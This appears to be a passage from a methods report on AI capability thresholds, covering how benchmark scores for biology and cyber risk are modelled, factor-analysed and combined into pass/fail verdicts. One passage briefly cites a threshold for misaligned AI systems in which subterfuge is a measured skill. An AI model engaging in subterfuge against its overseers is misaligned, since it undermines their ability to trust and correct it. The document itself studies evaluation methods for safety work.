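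An auditor can ask the developer's staff what they would do in such a case. If they would throw out the gain as contaminated, they believe in a quantity beyond the score. OpenAI acted on that belief when it checked Astra's ExploitBench score with a second test. A genuine but narrow skill is a more revealing case because it separates the reflective reading from the causal one. A developer might find that a new AI model is much better at designing DNA fragments but no better at any other biology. If the staff would then consider the model closer to the threshold, they are treating DNA design as a component.

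Psychologists can usually only imagine such interventions. Van Bork and colleagues note that nobody can manipulate a person's intelligence to see whether their IQ test answers change. Alcohol would probably lower the scores, but a researcher couldn't tell whether it had reduced intelligence or interfered with the answers directly. AI developers, by contrast, can copy a model, train one copy and keep the other for comparison.

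The ambiguity of the alcohol example remains. If practice on virology questions raises the scores on every biology test, the trained copy may know more biology, or it may only refuse fewer questions. If the practice raises only the virology score, the result can fit both the formative and the reflective reading. The two readings differ on whether the quantity of interest has risen, and settling that takes evidence from outside the scorecard, such as whether people get further in the laboratory with the trained copy.

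Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden (2003), in *The Theoretical Status of Latent Variables*, argue that the standard reflective model explains differences between test-takers but almost nothing about processes within any one of them. A factor that separates strong AI models from weak ones may therefore be a poor guide to what happens when a developer trains one of them further.

### Three scorecards

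If the biology tests in the Mythos 5.1 decision are meant to measure knowledge of virology, then scores on the long virology tasks and the questions with images are effects of that knowledge. An AI model that learned more virology should do better on both, and a developer could swap in other virology questions without changing what the tests measure.

The DNA test's result, by contrast, depends partly on how good the screening is, so stricter screening could lower an AI model's score even if the model hadn't changed. A model that scores higher is also more helpful with only one step, obtaining the material, which doesn't help someone who can't grow a virus. If the quantity being measured is the ability to help someone build a weapon, this test covers one component of it.

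The whole scorecard then combines both models. Similar tests reflect one skill, and several skills together make up the ability to help. Jarvis has seen researchers mix the two kinds of indicator in one scale by accident, which she takes as a sign that they were unclear about what they wanted to measure. Mixing them on purpose is fine if the two layers stay separate. Edwards criticizes formative measurement but offers a structure of this kind as an alternative, in which several tests reflect each facet and the facets cause the general quantity. If a facet has only one test, such as a single DNA test in a biology scorecard, an analyst can't estimate how much of the score is skill and how much is a quirk of the test, and has to assume a figure.

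OpenAI's evidence on Astra fits the reflective pattern better. The attacks on a browser, its engine and an operating system all draw on knowledge of how software fails, so general progress should improve all of them. OpenAI could have attacked another browser without changing its claim, because the targets are a sample from the "many" critical systems in the threshold's definition.

A phishing test would not fit this pattern, because skill at deceiving people has different causes from skill at reading machine code and puts different victims at risk. A developer could still include phishing in a cyber scorecard, but the scorecard would then measure something like "what an attacker needs", with a component for each need.

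Anthropic's threshold for misaligned AI systems in high-stakes settings is a checklist that combines skills such as subterfuge with people's reliance on the system and its access to sensitive assets. All four questions point to a formative reading. The items define the condition, and none can replace another. Giving an AI model more access doesn't make it better at subterfuge. Training affects the model's skill, while the company that uses the model decides what it can access.

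Other checklists are reflective. A doctor's checklist for influenza includes fever, cough and aching muscles because the virus causes all three. Psychiatric checklists are harder to classify, and Borsboom and colleagues leave open which model links the diagnostic criteria in the American psychiatric manual to mental disorders. An auditor who finds a checklist of warning signs in a safety framework should therefore ask the four questions about it too.

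### Skill, uplift and danger

The biology scorecard is hard to classify partly because people use "capability" to mean skill, uplift or danger. Skill is what an AI model can do with a given set of tools and prompts. Uplift is how much the model improves what people can do. Danger is the expected harm from making the model available, which also depends on who has access, who wants to cause harm and how good the defences are.

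Skill, uplift and danger can change independently, as a made-up example shows. Suppose novices complete 20% of the steps in a laboratory task with a search engine and 35% with an AI model, while trained virologists go from 80% to 82%. The uplift is 15 percentage points for novices and 2 for virologists, although the AI model's skill is the same. If the developer then restricts biology answers to approved laboratories, uplift for the public falls but the model's skill does not change. If DNA suppliers improve their screening, the danger can fall while the AI model remains just as useful for the laboratory task.

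The reflective reading fits skill best. The argument for it is Borsboom's realism, which holds that a latent variable exists independently of its measurement. Borsboom and colleagues start from the fact that test theory is largely about error. A tester who concludes that John is more intelligent than Jane can be wrong only if there is a true order. Someone who holds that the latent variable is just the score cannot explain this kind of error. They also have to accept that tests a and b measure one variable while tests b and c measure another, so they cannot say that all three measure the same thing.

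AI testers rely on this realism whenever they say that poor prompting hid an ability, or that an AI model did worse than it could have. Their reliance on it does not establish that any particular label names one ability. Borsboom and colleagues cite an experiment in which the researcher treated people's coin tosses as answers to test questions. The results perfectly fit the Rasch model, a standard reflective model, although coins have no ability. Larroulet Philippi suspects that even verbal and mathematical ability may be aggregates of different capacities. "Finding memory errors in browser code" is a good candidate for a reflective skill. "Biology" is more doubtful, since its parts might correlate only because they improve one another or because developers train for all of them.

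Uplift needs a mixed model, with both causal and reflective indicators. Benchmark scores are causal indicators because they measure the AI model's skill, which is one cause of uplift. Other causes include the person's own expertise and how well they judge the model's advice. The results of a trial with human participants, such as the gain in completed steps or the time saved, are effects of uplift, so they can serve as reflective indicators.

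Rhemtulla, van Bork and Borsboom (2015), in *Calling Models With Causal Indicators "Measurement Models" Implies More Than They Can Deliver*, argue that causes alone can't identify a latent variable, because an analyst can combine them in infinitely many ways and get a different variable each time. Effects can identify it because they have only that one cause in common. Once an analyst has a correct set of effects, the causes add nothing to the measurement, though they may still be interesting as predictors. A developer with a sound trial has therefore measured uplift and can use benchmarks to predict it in the next AI model. Without any trials, the developer has measured only things that probably contribute to uplift.

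Danger is formative. A simple version is

expected harm = number of attempts × chance that an attempt succeeds × harm per success

and the part due to the AI model is the difference between this figure with the model and without it. No single hidden property produces the number of people with bad intentions, the quality of DNA screening and the model's skill in virology. They needn't correlate, and leaving one out changes the result. Tests of the AI model can inform only some of the factors. Google DeepMind's biological threshold, which mentions additional expected harm, therefore needs information about the world that no benchmark contains.

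Danger also shows a limit of the realist argument by Borsboom and colleagues, who hold that realism about a latent variable implies a reflective model. A developer can be wrong about expected harm, which shows that expected harm has a true value but not that this value causes the indicators. A registry can likewise be wrong about population change, though nobody thinks that population change causes births.

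### The objections to formative scores

If uplift and danger have to be measured by their causes and components, the objections to formative measurement apply to a large part of any threshold scorecard. In *Reconsidering Formative Measurement*, Howell, Breivik and Wilcox (2007) stress interpretational confounding, in which a variable's meaning in the analysis differs from the one the researcher intended. This happens because the analyst needs outcomes to estimate the indicators' weights. *Studying Socioeconomic Status* (2022) gives the example of a model in which income, education, occupational prestige and wealth form socioeconomic status, which in turn affects depression and prosociality, the tendency to help others. To estimate the model, the researcher has to represent status as whatever depression and prosociality have in common. This is a strange definition of status, and using different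 outcomes would produce a different variable with the same name.

The weights in a "weapons capability" score could depend on which outcome the developer wants to predict. Weights chosen to predict how experts rate written plans would probably favour tests of knowledge, while weights chosen to predict success at the laboratory bench might favour tests of troubleshooting. Two companies could therefore use the same tests and report the same label but mean different things by it.

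Howell and colleagues conclude that formative measurement is less attractive than reflective measurement and that researchers should choose reflective measures whenever possible. Edwards goes further and recommends abandoning formative models, partly because he considers their constructs ambiguous. He compares these constructs to a survey question that asks for a single rating of an employee's task performance, dedication and helpfulness to colleagues. A middling rating could mean the employee is middling on all three, or excellent on one and poor on another. Survey designers would split the question into three, and Edwards sees no point in splitting it only to combine the answers again.

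Knowing the weights doesn't fully resolve the ambiguity, because the spread of the indicators also matters. For a sum of uncorrelated scores with equal weights, the variance of the total is the sum of the variances. Suppose two tests have become easy, so that scores across AI models have a standard deviation of 0.05 on each, while a harder third test has one of 0.15. The hard test then accounts for 0.0225 of a total variance of 0.0275, or about 82%, so differences in the total are mostly differences on that test, despite the equal weights. Benchmarks keep getting easier for AI models, so this can happen to an index without anyone changing it.

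Edwards also denies that a part can cause its whole, since a cause and its effect must be distinct. This is a good objection to calling DNA design a cause of an index that contains it. It is a weaker objection to the claim that skill at DNA design causes uplift, because uplift happens to people.

In *Interpretational Confounding Is Due to Misspecification, Not to Type of Indicator*, Bollen (2007) replied to Howell and colleagues that a correctly specified model wouldn't have the problem. If status is one variable with real effects on depression and prosociality, the weights of income and education should be the same, apart from scale and sampling error, whichever outcome the researcher uses. If they aren't, the model is wrong. Bollen and Bauldry later attributed much of the disagreement to a difference in subject, since the instability Howell and colleagues described is normal for composites,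 while Bollen was writing about causal indicators.

Bollen and Diamantopoulos (*In Defense of Causal-Formative Indicators*, 2017) examine seven common criticisms of causal indicators and find flaws in all of them. They argue that some criticisms confuse causal indicators with composites, and that others treat problems shared by all indicators as specific to causal ones. They count interpretational confounding among the shared problems. Reflective models can suffer from it too. If a developer replaces half the biology tests with tests that require a lot of programming, the common factor will shift towards programming, whatever it is called. Howell and colleagues accept that reflective models can have this problem, but consider it particularly relevant to formative ones.

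Rhemtulla and colleagues accept that confounding comes from misspecified models but think this understates the problem. To identify the latent variable, the analyst has to assume that it explains everything the outcomes have in common. That is plausible for two questions about the same attitude, but less plausible for a laboratory trial and an expert rating, which might also both depend on how clearly the AI model writes. Rhemtulla and colleagues do not object to composites that use fixed weights, provided nobody says that the indicators "measure" the composite.

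*The Fallacy of the Theoretical Meaning of Formative Constructs* (2018) counts Bollen and Diamantopoulos among a few exceptions in a literature that mostly rejects formative measurement. The critics are right that a list of causes can't by itself show how much of the effect is present, but that doesn't make danger a reflective quantity. A developer who needs to track danger can fix the formula in advance and call the result an index.

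### Total cholesterol and "overall cyber"

Adding immigrants to births makes sense because both are numbers of people. Adding scores for exploit writing and phishing is more like adding income to education, which have no common unit. Putting each on a standard scale makes the addition possible but doesn't justify it. Larroulet Philippi discusses the non-ambiguity criterion, under which such a total is coherent only if its components have the same effect on the outcomes of interest.

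In an example from Peter Spirtes and Richard Scheines, total cholesterol has no single effect on heart disease because it combines low-density (LDL) cholesterol, which promotes the disease, with high-density (HDL) cholesterol, which protects against it. If a drug raises someone's total by 20 points, the effect on their heart depends on which component rose. If both components had the same effect, a doctor interested in heart disease could ignore the difference between them.

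When tests use different units, we have to account for their weights. Let C = Σw_i·x_i be the score and b_i the effect of component i on the outcome. Gaining one point of C through component i changes the outcome by b_i / w_i, so the score is unambiguous if this ratio is the same for every component. Weights proportional to the effects make the ratios equal for one outcome, but the same weights work for a second outcome only if the effects on it have the same proportions. Edwards discusses this proportionality constraint, and failure to meet it is one of the seven criticisms that Bollen and Diamantopoulos reject.

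Suppose a developer reports an "overall cyber" score that combines a test of exploit writing with a test of phishing. Suppose also that a point of exploit writing raises the risk of break-ins at well-defended companies three times as much as a point of phishing does, and that the ratio is reversed for fraud against the public. The two tests should then be weighted 3 to 1 for break-ins and 1 to 3 for fraud, so no single set of weights suits both. If an AI model's score rises by ten points, the model has become more dangerous to someone, but readers can't tell from the score whether that means companies, the public or both.

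The effects might even have opposite signs, as with cholesterol. An AI model that is good at finding flaws also helps defenders repair them, so it could reduce break-ins if defenders get to use it first. Skill at phishing has no obvious benefit of this kind.

One remedy is to drop the overall score and report the components separately. Larroulet Philippi defends another, using the biological concept of adaptedness, or how well an organism matches its environment. A flying lemur's gliding membranes, night vision and mottled fur have no common unit, but a biologist can still combine them by weighting each according to how well it predicts survival in a given environment. The weights should change if the biologist wants to predict reproduction instead, so the instability that troubled the critics is a normal result of asking a different question.

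Such an aggregate predicts or summarises. Larroulet Philippi doesn't claim that it causes anything, so it need not satisfy the non-ambiguity criterion. A tailored cyber score could be "the expected share of attacks on hardened company networks that succeed, given these test results". A developer could use this score to decide when to strengthen safeguards, but not which skill to suppress to make the AI model safer, because a test may predict success even if the skill it measures doesn't contribute to it.

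This approach requires someone to choose one well-defined criterion. Larroulet Philippi doubts that socioeconomic status has an obvious one and expects more from verbal and mathematical ability, whose tests people already defend as predictors of graduation. "Overall cyber" looks more like socioeconomic status, since break-ins, fraud and sabotage could each reasonably serve as the criterion. OpenAI's Critical definition is narrower, so it is easier to use. An aggregate tailored to it would also depend on a particular environment, as the lemur's does, so the developer would have to re-estimate the weights when defenders patch their systems or change their methods.

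## Testing whether capability scores reflect one underlying ability

If a developer says that several biology tests all reflect one ability, an auditor with results from enough AI models can check that claim against the correlations between the tests. Most published checks of this kind use general benchmarks, such as mathematics and coding, so their implications for biology and cyber tests are not immediately clear.

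### Four tests and six correlations

Since correlations in the reflective model are products of loadings, four tests with loadings of 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6 should correlate like this:

| | Test 2 | Test 3 | Test 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test 1 | 0.72 | 0.63 | 0.54 |
| Test 2 | | 0.56 | 0.48 |
| Test 3 | | | 0.42 |

An auditor sees the correlations but not the loadings. However, there are three ways to split four tests into two pairs, and multiplying the correlations of the two pairs always uses each loading exactly once. So

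r₁₂·r₃₄ = r₁₃·r₂₄ = r₁₄·r₂₃ = λ₁·λ₂·λ₃·λ₄

In the example, 0.72 × 0.42, 0.63 × 0.48 and 0.54 × 0.56 all equal 0.3024. Statisticians call the difference between two of these products a tetrad. If one ability explains all the correlations, every tetrad is zero, or "vanishes".

Now suppose that tests 3 and 4 are both multiple choice, and that some AI models are good at multiple choice itself. The correlation between the two tests might then be 0.60 instead of 0.42. In that case r₁₂·r₃₄ is 0.432 while the other two products are still 0.3024, so the claim of a single ability fails. Since r₁₂·r₃₄ is the product that differs, the extra correlation is probably between tests 1 and 2 or between tests 3 and 4.

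Checking whether scores reflect one underlying ability requires at least four tests. With three tests, a one-factor model has three loadings to fit three correlations, so it can fit almost any three positive correlations. A scorecard with only three biology tests is therefore unlikely to fail the check, whatever the results.

Many AI studies instead report the share of variance explained by the first principal component, which is the weighted sum of test scores that captures as much of the variation between AI models as possible. That share is 67% for the original four tests and 69% after the change that made the single-ability model fail. A large first component is therefore poor evidence for a single ability, since an irrelevant shared format can make it larger.

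### Factor analysis and the two kinds of validity

With more tests, researchers use factor analysis. It extends the reflective equation to several latent variables, called factors:

x = L·f + e

In the factor model x = Lf + e, x is the list of an AI model's test scores, f the list of its factor values, L the table of loadings and e the list of errors. An exploratory analysis estimates all the loadings from the data, while in a confirmatory analysis the researcher sets some to zero beforehand, for example by assuming that a virology test does not depend on cyber skill. The researcher then checks how closely the correlations predicted by the factor model match the observed ones. RMSEA is a common measure of the mismatch. Social scientists usually accept values up to about 0.10 and call values up to 0.06 excellent.

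Researchers often choose the number of factors by parallel analysis, which keeps a factor only if it accounts for more variance than its counterpart in random data of the same size.

Principal component analysis resembles factor analysis but has no error term, so it treats every quirk of a benchmark as part of a capability. *Intelligence Is What the Intelligence Test Measures. Seriously* (2014) classes it as a formative model, because a component is a weighted total of the scores and puts no restrictions on the data. Reporting that the first component explains 80% of the variance therefore summarises the scores without testing an explanation of them.

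A claim that tests measure a specific ability needs evidence of both convergent validity, meaning that tests of the same ability correlate strongly, and discriminant validity, meaning that they correlate less with tests of other abilities. If four biology tests correlate at 0.8 with one another and also at 0.8 with coding tests, the developer has shown that the biology tests measure something in common, but not that it is biology ability.

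### What the benchmark studies found

In 2023 Burnell and colleagues made the first attempt to test whether one ability underlies capability scores, using 29 AI models. They identified three factors, which they called comprehension, language modelling and reasoning, but their statistical model fitted poorly. In 2024 Ilić and Gignac analysed 591 models and found a general factor that explained about 66% of the variance, which they preferred to call achievement rather than intelligence. Ren, Basart and colleagues showed in *Safetywashing* (2024) that many AI "safety" benchmarks rank models in much the same order as general capability does. A developer could therefore present an ordinary gain in capability as progress on safety.

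The 2026 work uses larger samples and stricter tests. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, a thesis by Ryan Kearns, analyses 4,395 openly available models on 19 sets of puzzles, which range from detecting sarcasm to tracking shuffled objects. The average rank correlation between sets was 0.64. In a standard five-factor model, the largest factor accounted for 72% of the variance that the five explained together. Models with more parameters tended to score higher on that factor, and Kearns argues that the factor is a proxy for model size.

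The evidence for the role of model size is mixed. Kearns's alternative model, in which size influences the abilities, has no dominant factor, and its three main factors hold 41%, 36% and 14% of the explained variance. But it also rescales the scores so that a gain near the floor or ceiling of a test counts for more. When Kearns fitted a version with the rescaling but without size, the main factors held 41%, 37% and 14%, so rescaling alone was enough to break up the dominant factor. A better argument for the role of size is that controlling for it lowered the average correlation from 0.64 to 0.48, a substantial drop that still leaves most of the correlation in place. Kearns's model also predicted 12 of 19 held-out sets better than its main rival, but the average improvement was well within what chance could produce (p = 0.64).

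In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) tested convergent and discriminant validity. They ran 53 AI models on 56 benchmarks, dropped eight that were saturated or sensitive to answer format, and grouped the remaining 48 by the concept each is meant to measure. Model rankings agreed about as well between knowledge and reasoning benchmarks as within either group, so knowledge and reasoning passed the convergent test but failed the discriminant one. Many safety benchmarks failed the convergent test because rankings on two benchmarks of "bias" or "refusal" often agreed little.

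Desai and colleagues then repeated the comparison on individual questions. For each pair of benchmarks, they predicted held-out answers once with a single shared ability and once with a separate ability for each benchmark. They measured accuracy by AUC, which is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect prediction. Separate abilities raised AUC by 0.011 when one benchmark tested reasoning and the other knowledge, and by 0.016 when both tested reasoning, so separating reasoning from knowledge helped no more than separating two reasoning benchmarks. The method can detect a real difference, since separate abilities raised AUC by 0.062 for pairs that combined refusing harmful requests with refusing harmless ones.

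Two benchmarks with the same scoring format tended to correlate more, and this effect was about twice that of sharing a concept (0.275 against 0.138). When Desai and colleagues distinguished only between benchmarks that use an AI model as the judge and all others, the effect of the concept disappeared. If a developer's biology tests all use the same AI grader, their results might agree because of the grader.

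A low correlation isn't necessarily a defect, because a safety concept may be a composite, like the Apgar score, which combines five signs of a newborn's health.

Zhu (2026), in *One Capability or Many?*, used a public leaderboard to ask whether benchmarks of paid work measure anything beyond general ability. Zhu included 421 configurations from the leaderboard, each consisting of one AI model at one reasoning setting. Of these, 96 had scores on all twelve benchmarks, including the four that cover paid work. Zhu fixed the hypotheses and pass marks before the analysis and reports the hypotheses that failed.

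The structural test required the economic benchmarks to form their own factor after an adjustment for release date. They didn't, because parallel analysis kept only one factor. The four economic benchmarks grouped together only when Zhu forced the analysis to extract three factors.

In the predictive test, Zhu held out one economic benchmark at a time and predicted it from the other eleven. A simple average of the eleven explained 77% of the variance in the held-out scores, and three factors explained 81%. Using the three factors reduced squared error by a small amount, 0.037, but the 95% interval (0.019 to 0.055) excluded zero. The three factors predicted better than the average with linear methods but worse with methods based on decision trees, which fitted the data less well.

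The two tests disagree because they use different criteria. The next dimension counted as a factor only if it held more variance than random data would produce. For 96 configurations, that threshold was 1.57 times the variance of a single benchmark, and the dimension held only 0.91 times. A dimension can improve prediction slightly but steadily without meeting that threshold. The extra information wasn't specifically economic, since three factors also predicted the eight academic benchmarks better on average. When the target was an economic benchmark, the eleven predictors always included the other three, and Zhu acknowledges that withholding all four at once would have been a stronger test.

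Even if biology tests form no separate factor in a structural test, that result alone doesn't show that a scorecard can replace them with an average of general benchmarks.

In *AI Cartography*, Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (2026) compared six possible structures using individual answers from more than 4,000 AI models on six benchmarks. They preferred a bifactor model, in which each question depends on a general factor and on a separate factor for its benchmark. It had an RMSEA of 0.05 and predicted held-out answers with an AUC of 0.95. The model with only a general factor did slightly worse, with an RMSEA of 0.06 and an AUC of 0.90.

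Two further checks weaken the apparent support for a general ability plus one specific ability per benchmark. When Hardy and colleagues randomly reassigned questions to benchmarks, the flexible models still fitted well, so part of their success came from flexibility. Some pairs of questions also correlated more than any of the six structures could explain.

Ranking the AI models by the general factor instead of the leaderboard average produced a similar overall order, with a rank correlation of 0.86, but only one of the models in the top 1% by the average was also in the top 1% by the general factor. This is the study's most worrying result for threshold decisions, because a threshold for frontier AI mostly concerns the models in that top 1%.

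A strong first factor or component also appears in several other studies, including Krakauer's *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026), *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026), and *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress.

| Study | Data | Share of the first factor or component |
|---|---|---|
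| Ren and colleagues | 26 chat models, 12 benchmarks | 71% of all variance |
| *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* | 4,395 models, 19 sets of puzzles | 72% of the variance that five factors explain |
| Zhu | 96 configurations, 12 benchmarks | 79% of all variance, or 75% of the variance that three factors explain |
| *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* | 156 models, 10 benchmarks | 75% of all variance |
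| Krakauer | 19 models, 5 benchmarks | 90% of all variance |
| Epoch AI | Benchmarks from 2023 onwards, with missing scores estimated | About half of all variance |

The percentages of variance that studies attribute to a factor are not directly comparable. Some are shares of the total variance in scores, while others are shares of only the variance explained by the extracted factors, a share that would be 100% if the researcher extracted just one. The percentages also depend on which benchmarks and AI models are in the data. The number of factors is debatable too. In *Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks* (2026), one factor explains almost 70% of the variance, but parallel analysis allows up to three.

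### Scale, dates and shared ancestry

AI models are less independent of one another than human test-takers are, and developers design each generation of models to beat the last one's test scores. Both differences inflate the general factor.

Newer AI models are usually larger and trained on better data with better methods, so they are better at almost everything. If a dataset includes one model from 2019 and another from 2025, any two benchmarks will rank them in the same order. In *benchmark correlations*, Epoch AI reports a median rank correlation of 0.79 between benchmarks in the same category and 0.68 between benchmarks in different categories, and warns that a wide range of release dates raises these correlations. In Zhu's data, release date explained about half the variation in the dominant factor. Adjusting for it cut the factor's share from 74.5% to 59.6%, but with 96 configurations,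 the interval for this drop ran from −5 to 33 percentage points.

Adjusting for release date also removes real progress, because newer models are more capable. The adjusted results show only how AI models released at about the same time differ. This is useful to a developer comparing a new model with its rivals, but not to one measuring how far its models have moved towards a threshold since last year.

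Krakauer avoids the trend over time by analysing separate periods. On four benchmarks, the first component explained 92% of the variance for models from March 2023 to March 2024 and 64% for models from September 2024 on, after reasoning models arrived. If real, this drop would be important because it would mean that capabilities are becoming less closely related. But the first figure is based on eight AI models and the second on four, and Krakauer treats the change as descriptive.

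Samples are small because there are few frontier models. The standard error of a correlation r among n independent models is roughly (1 − r²)/√n. With 30 models, a correlation of 0.42 has a standard error of 0.15, so an auditor could barely distinguish it from the 0.60 that broke the pattern in the tetrad example. With 400 models, the standard error falls to 0.04 and the difference is clear.

Many of the thousands of models on an open leaderboard are modified copies of the same few originals, so they aren't independent data points. Kearns's source listed 4,576 models with only 64 architectures. Hardy and colleagues call this pseudo-replication. Treating these models as independent makes estimates look more precise than they are and biases the results towards the most popular model families. Models from different developers also learn from overlapping internet text, so scores on two tests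 may correlate because the same documents help with both.

Systematic errors are another problem. *Position* points out that theories of human testing treat mistakes as noise, whereas an AI model's score shifts systematically with the phrasing of a question, the sampling settings and the surrounding instructions. If one system prompt makes a model score too low on all five biology tests, the scores will still agree with one another. Factor analysis would then count the shared error as part of the ability.

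### How a general factor can arise without a general ability

Even perfect data with vanishing tetrads would not prove a single cause. Godfrey Thomson made this argument about human intelligence in 1916, and a version with numbers is easy to build. Suppose that AI models differ in 100 unrelated skills, and that a test score is the sum of the skills the test requires. Four tests require 81, 64, 49 and 36 skills, chosen at random. The first two will share about 52 of them (0.81 × 0.64 × 100), which gives a correlation of

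51.84 / √(81 × 64) = 0.72

The other pairs work the same way, and on average the correlations exactly match those in the table of four tests, where the loadings are 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6. Every tetrad vanishes even though no general ability exists. A test has a high loading only because it draws on many skills. This is a problem for anyone who uses long, complex tasks as the best measures of a general capability, since such tasks draw on many skills by design.

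Another explanation is mutualism, which van der Maas and colleagues proposed for human intelligence in 2006. In their model, abilities such as memory, spatial skill and language help one another to develop. A minimal version with two abilities is

x₁ = k₁ + m·x₂

x₂ = k₂ + m·x₁

where k₁ and k₂ are independent starting resources with equal variance and m is how much each ability helps the other. Solving the two equations gives a correlation of 2m/(1 + m²). With m = 0.4 it is 0.69, although the resources are unrelated and nothing acts on both abilities from outside. With many abilities that help one another, all tests correlate positively and factor analysis finds a general factor, usually called g.

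*Intelligence Is What the Intelligence Test Measures. Seriously* argues that under mutualism, g would be an index like the Dow Jones average, which summarises share prices without causing them. Mutualism is at least plausible for AI, since practice at reading code might help a model with logic puzzles and vice versa. Whether it describes the training of AI models is an open question, and benchmark correlations can't settle it.

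Developers' choices may explain the correlation between benchmark scores more simply than a single underlying ability does. Epoch AI distinguishes a "deep" world, where one ability governs performance on superficially unrelated tasks, from a "contingent" world, where abilities are unrelated but developers pay to improve each one because customers want them all. Benchmark scores look roughly the same in both. Epoch AI finds some evidence for the contingent world in its second component, which separates Anthropic's Claude models from others. Claude models did relatively well on tasks that require acting on a computer and relatively badly on vision and advanced mathematics, which matches what Anthropic was known to prioritise. The component is only borderline significant, so this is weak evidence at most.

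The difference matters when a developer uses a general score as a stand-in for a dangerous ability. If the two are correlated only because developers train for both, the stand-in works only as long as they keep doing so. A company could leave pathogen research out of its training data and build an excellent general model that is weak at virology. A group with money and a specialised dataset could build a model that is strong at virology but weak in general, and a general score would not reveal the danger.

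### Whether biology and cyber scores add anything

Ren and colleagues have the most direct data. They compared their general capability score with results on the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy, a set of multiple-choice questions about hazardous knowledge. Across chat models, the rank correlation with accuracy was 0.875 for biology, 0.811 for chemistry and 0.860 for cybersecurity. (They report these as negative numbers because they scored the benchmark so that less hazardous knowledge counted as better.)

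The first component explained 71% of the variance in the twelve general benchmarks, so a typical one correlated with it at about √0.71, or 0.84. By that standard, the three hazardous-knowledge tests behaved like additional general benchmarks. Biology accuracy correlated even more closely with training compute, at 0.911.

Some of the variance that the general score doesn't explain is surely noise. If repeated runs of a test correlate at 0.80, the test's correlation with a perfectly reliable general score can't be expected to exceed √0.80, or 0.89. A biology test with that reliability and a correlation of 0.875 with the general score would add almost no information beyond it.

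But these are 2024 results for chat models, some of them very small, on questions that test knowledge. A frontier scorecard contains long tasks, design problems and expert ratings, and there is little public data for running the same analysis on those. The analysis would need results from dozens of AI models, preferably without safeguards, because otherwise a refusal looks like ignorance. A developer that tests only its own models won't have enough data.

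The high correlations also come from a sample that mixes very weak models with much stronger ones. Frontier models resemble one another more closely, and this lowers the correlation even if biology depends on general ability in exactly the same way. If the spread of general ability shrinks to a fraction u of what it was, while the scatter around the trend stays the same, a correlation r becomes

r′ = r·u / √(1 − r² + r²·u²)

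Treating 0.875 as an ordinary correlation and setting u to one third gives a correlation of about 0.52 among frontier models. General capability would then explain roughly a quarter of the variation in their biology scores, down from three quarters in the full sample. The rest could be biology-specific skill or noise, and measuring the noise requires repeated runs. So a biology test that looks redundant on a broad leaderboard might still be informative for the comparison a developer has to make among frontier models.

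Another reason to keep the biology score is that developers can try to remove hazardous knowledge from a model while leaving its other abilities alone. Ren and colleagues recommend the hazardous-knowledge benchmark partly for measuring whether such methods work. If they do, the biology score falls but the general score doesn't, so a correlation found in untreated models is little help in predicting the treated model's biology score from its general score.

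An auditor who can get the data should run both of Zhu's tests on the dangerous-capability scores, with a few changes. When predicting scores on a biology test, they should withhold all the other biology tests too, so that the prediction uses only general benchmarks. They should use AI models from a narrow range of dates and count closely related models as one. They should also repeat each test to measure how much of the variation in its scores is noise. If general scores predict everything except the noise, the developer's biology threshold is in practice a threshold for general capability, and the developer should describe it that way.

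If something is left over, only evidence from outside the scorecard could show whether it is skill at biology, familiarity with a test format or the effect of refusals. The low DNA result for Mythos 5.1 is an obvious candidate. One result from one AI model can't show whether DNA design is a separate ability, but the same gap across twenty unrelated models would be hard to dismiss.

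## Combining test results into one verdict

An AI developer that knows what its tests measure still has to combine the results into a yes-or-no verdict, which can depend as much on the method of combining them as on the AI model. Researchers who build international rankings such as the Human Development Index have argued about the same problem for decades.

### Four choices, in order

The standard guide is the OECD's *Handbook on Constructing Composite Indicators* (2008), written with the European Commission's research centre. Four of the choices in its ten steps most affect a threshold verdict: which indicators to use, how to put them on a common scale, how to weight them, and how to aggregate them.

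The choice of indicators limits every later step. The handbook warns against mixing inputs with outputs, as when an innovation index adds research spending to the number of new products. Averaging benchmark scores with results from an uplift trial in a biology scorecard is the same mistake, because the skill that benchmarks measure is one of the causes of uplift. Developers also have to decide how to handle missing results. Skipping a test and averaging the rest in effect assumes that the AI model would have scored its average on the missing test.

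All weights, including equal ones, are "essentially value judgements", according to the OECD handbook. If a scorecard has six tests of knowledge and one of laboratory work, weighting the tests equally gives knowledge six sevenths of the total. Alternatively, experts can divide a fixed number of points among the indicators, which is workable for up to 10 or 12 indicators, according to the handbook.

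### Four rules and three AI models

Let x₁, …, x_k be the scores on k tests, and let the weights w₁, …, w_k add up to 1. The arithmetic mean is

M = Σw_i·x_i

and the geometric mean is

G = x₁^w₁ · x₂^w₂ · … · x_k^w_k

With three equally weighted tests, the arithmetic mean M is the sum of the scores divided by three, and the geometric mean G is the cube root of their product. For either mean, the threshold counts as met if the result reaches the cut-off. The all-must-pass verdict depends only on whether the lowest score reaches the cut-off, and the any-pass verdict only on whether the highest does.

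Suppose a developer tests three AI models on knowledge, troubleshooting and acquisition (of materials), and sets the cut-off at 60, an arbitrary figure here.

| AI model | Knowledge, troubleshooting, acquisition | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean | Lowest score | Highest score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90, 90, 20 | 66.7 (met) | 54.5 | 20 | 90 (met) |
| B | 65, 65, 65 | 65.0 (met) | 65.0 (met) | 65 (met) | 65 (met) |
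| C | 85, 40, 50 | 58.3 | 55.4 | 40 | 85 (met) |

AI models A and B meet the threshold under the arithmetic mean. Only B meets it under the geometric mean or the all-must-pass rule, and all three models meet it under the any-pass rule. A ranks first by the arithmetic mean but last by the geometric mean.

Both means are compensatory, but they differ in how many points on one test make up for a lost point on another. With equal weights, the arithmetic mean lets one extra point on any test make up for one lost point on any other. With the geometric mean, making up for a lost point on test i takes x_j/x_i extra points on test j. A therefore needs 90/20, or 4.5, extra points on knowledge to make up for one lost point on acquisition. B needs only one, because its scores are equal.

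### Rescaling one test

The scores so far are percentages of a perfect result. Suppose the developer instead rescales acquisition so that the human expert average of 80% counts as 100. This multiplies every acquisition score by 1.25. C's acquisition score rises from 50 to 62.5 and its arithmetic mean from 58.3 to 62.5, so C now meets the threshold even though its capabilities haven't changed. B also overtakes A, by 70.4 to 68.3.

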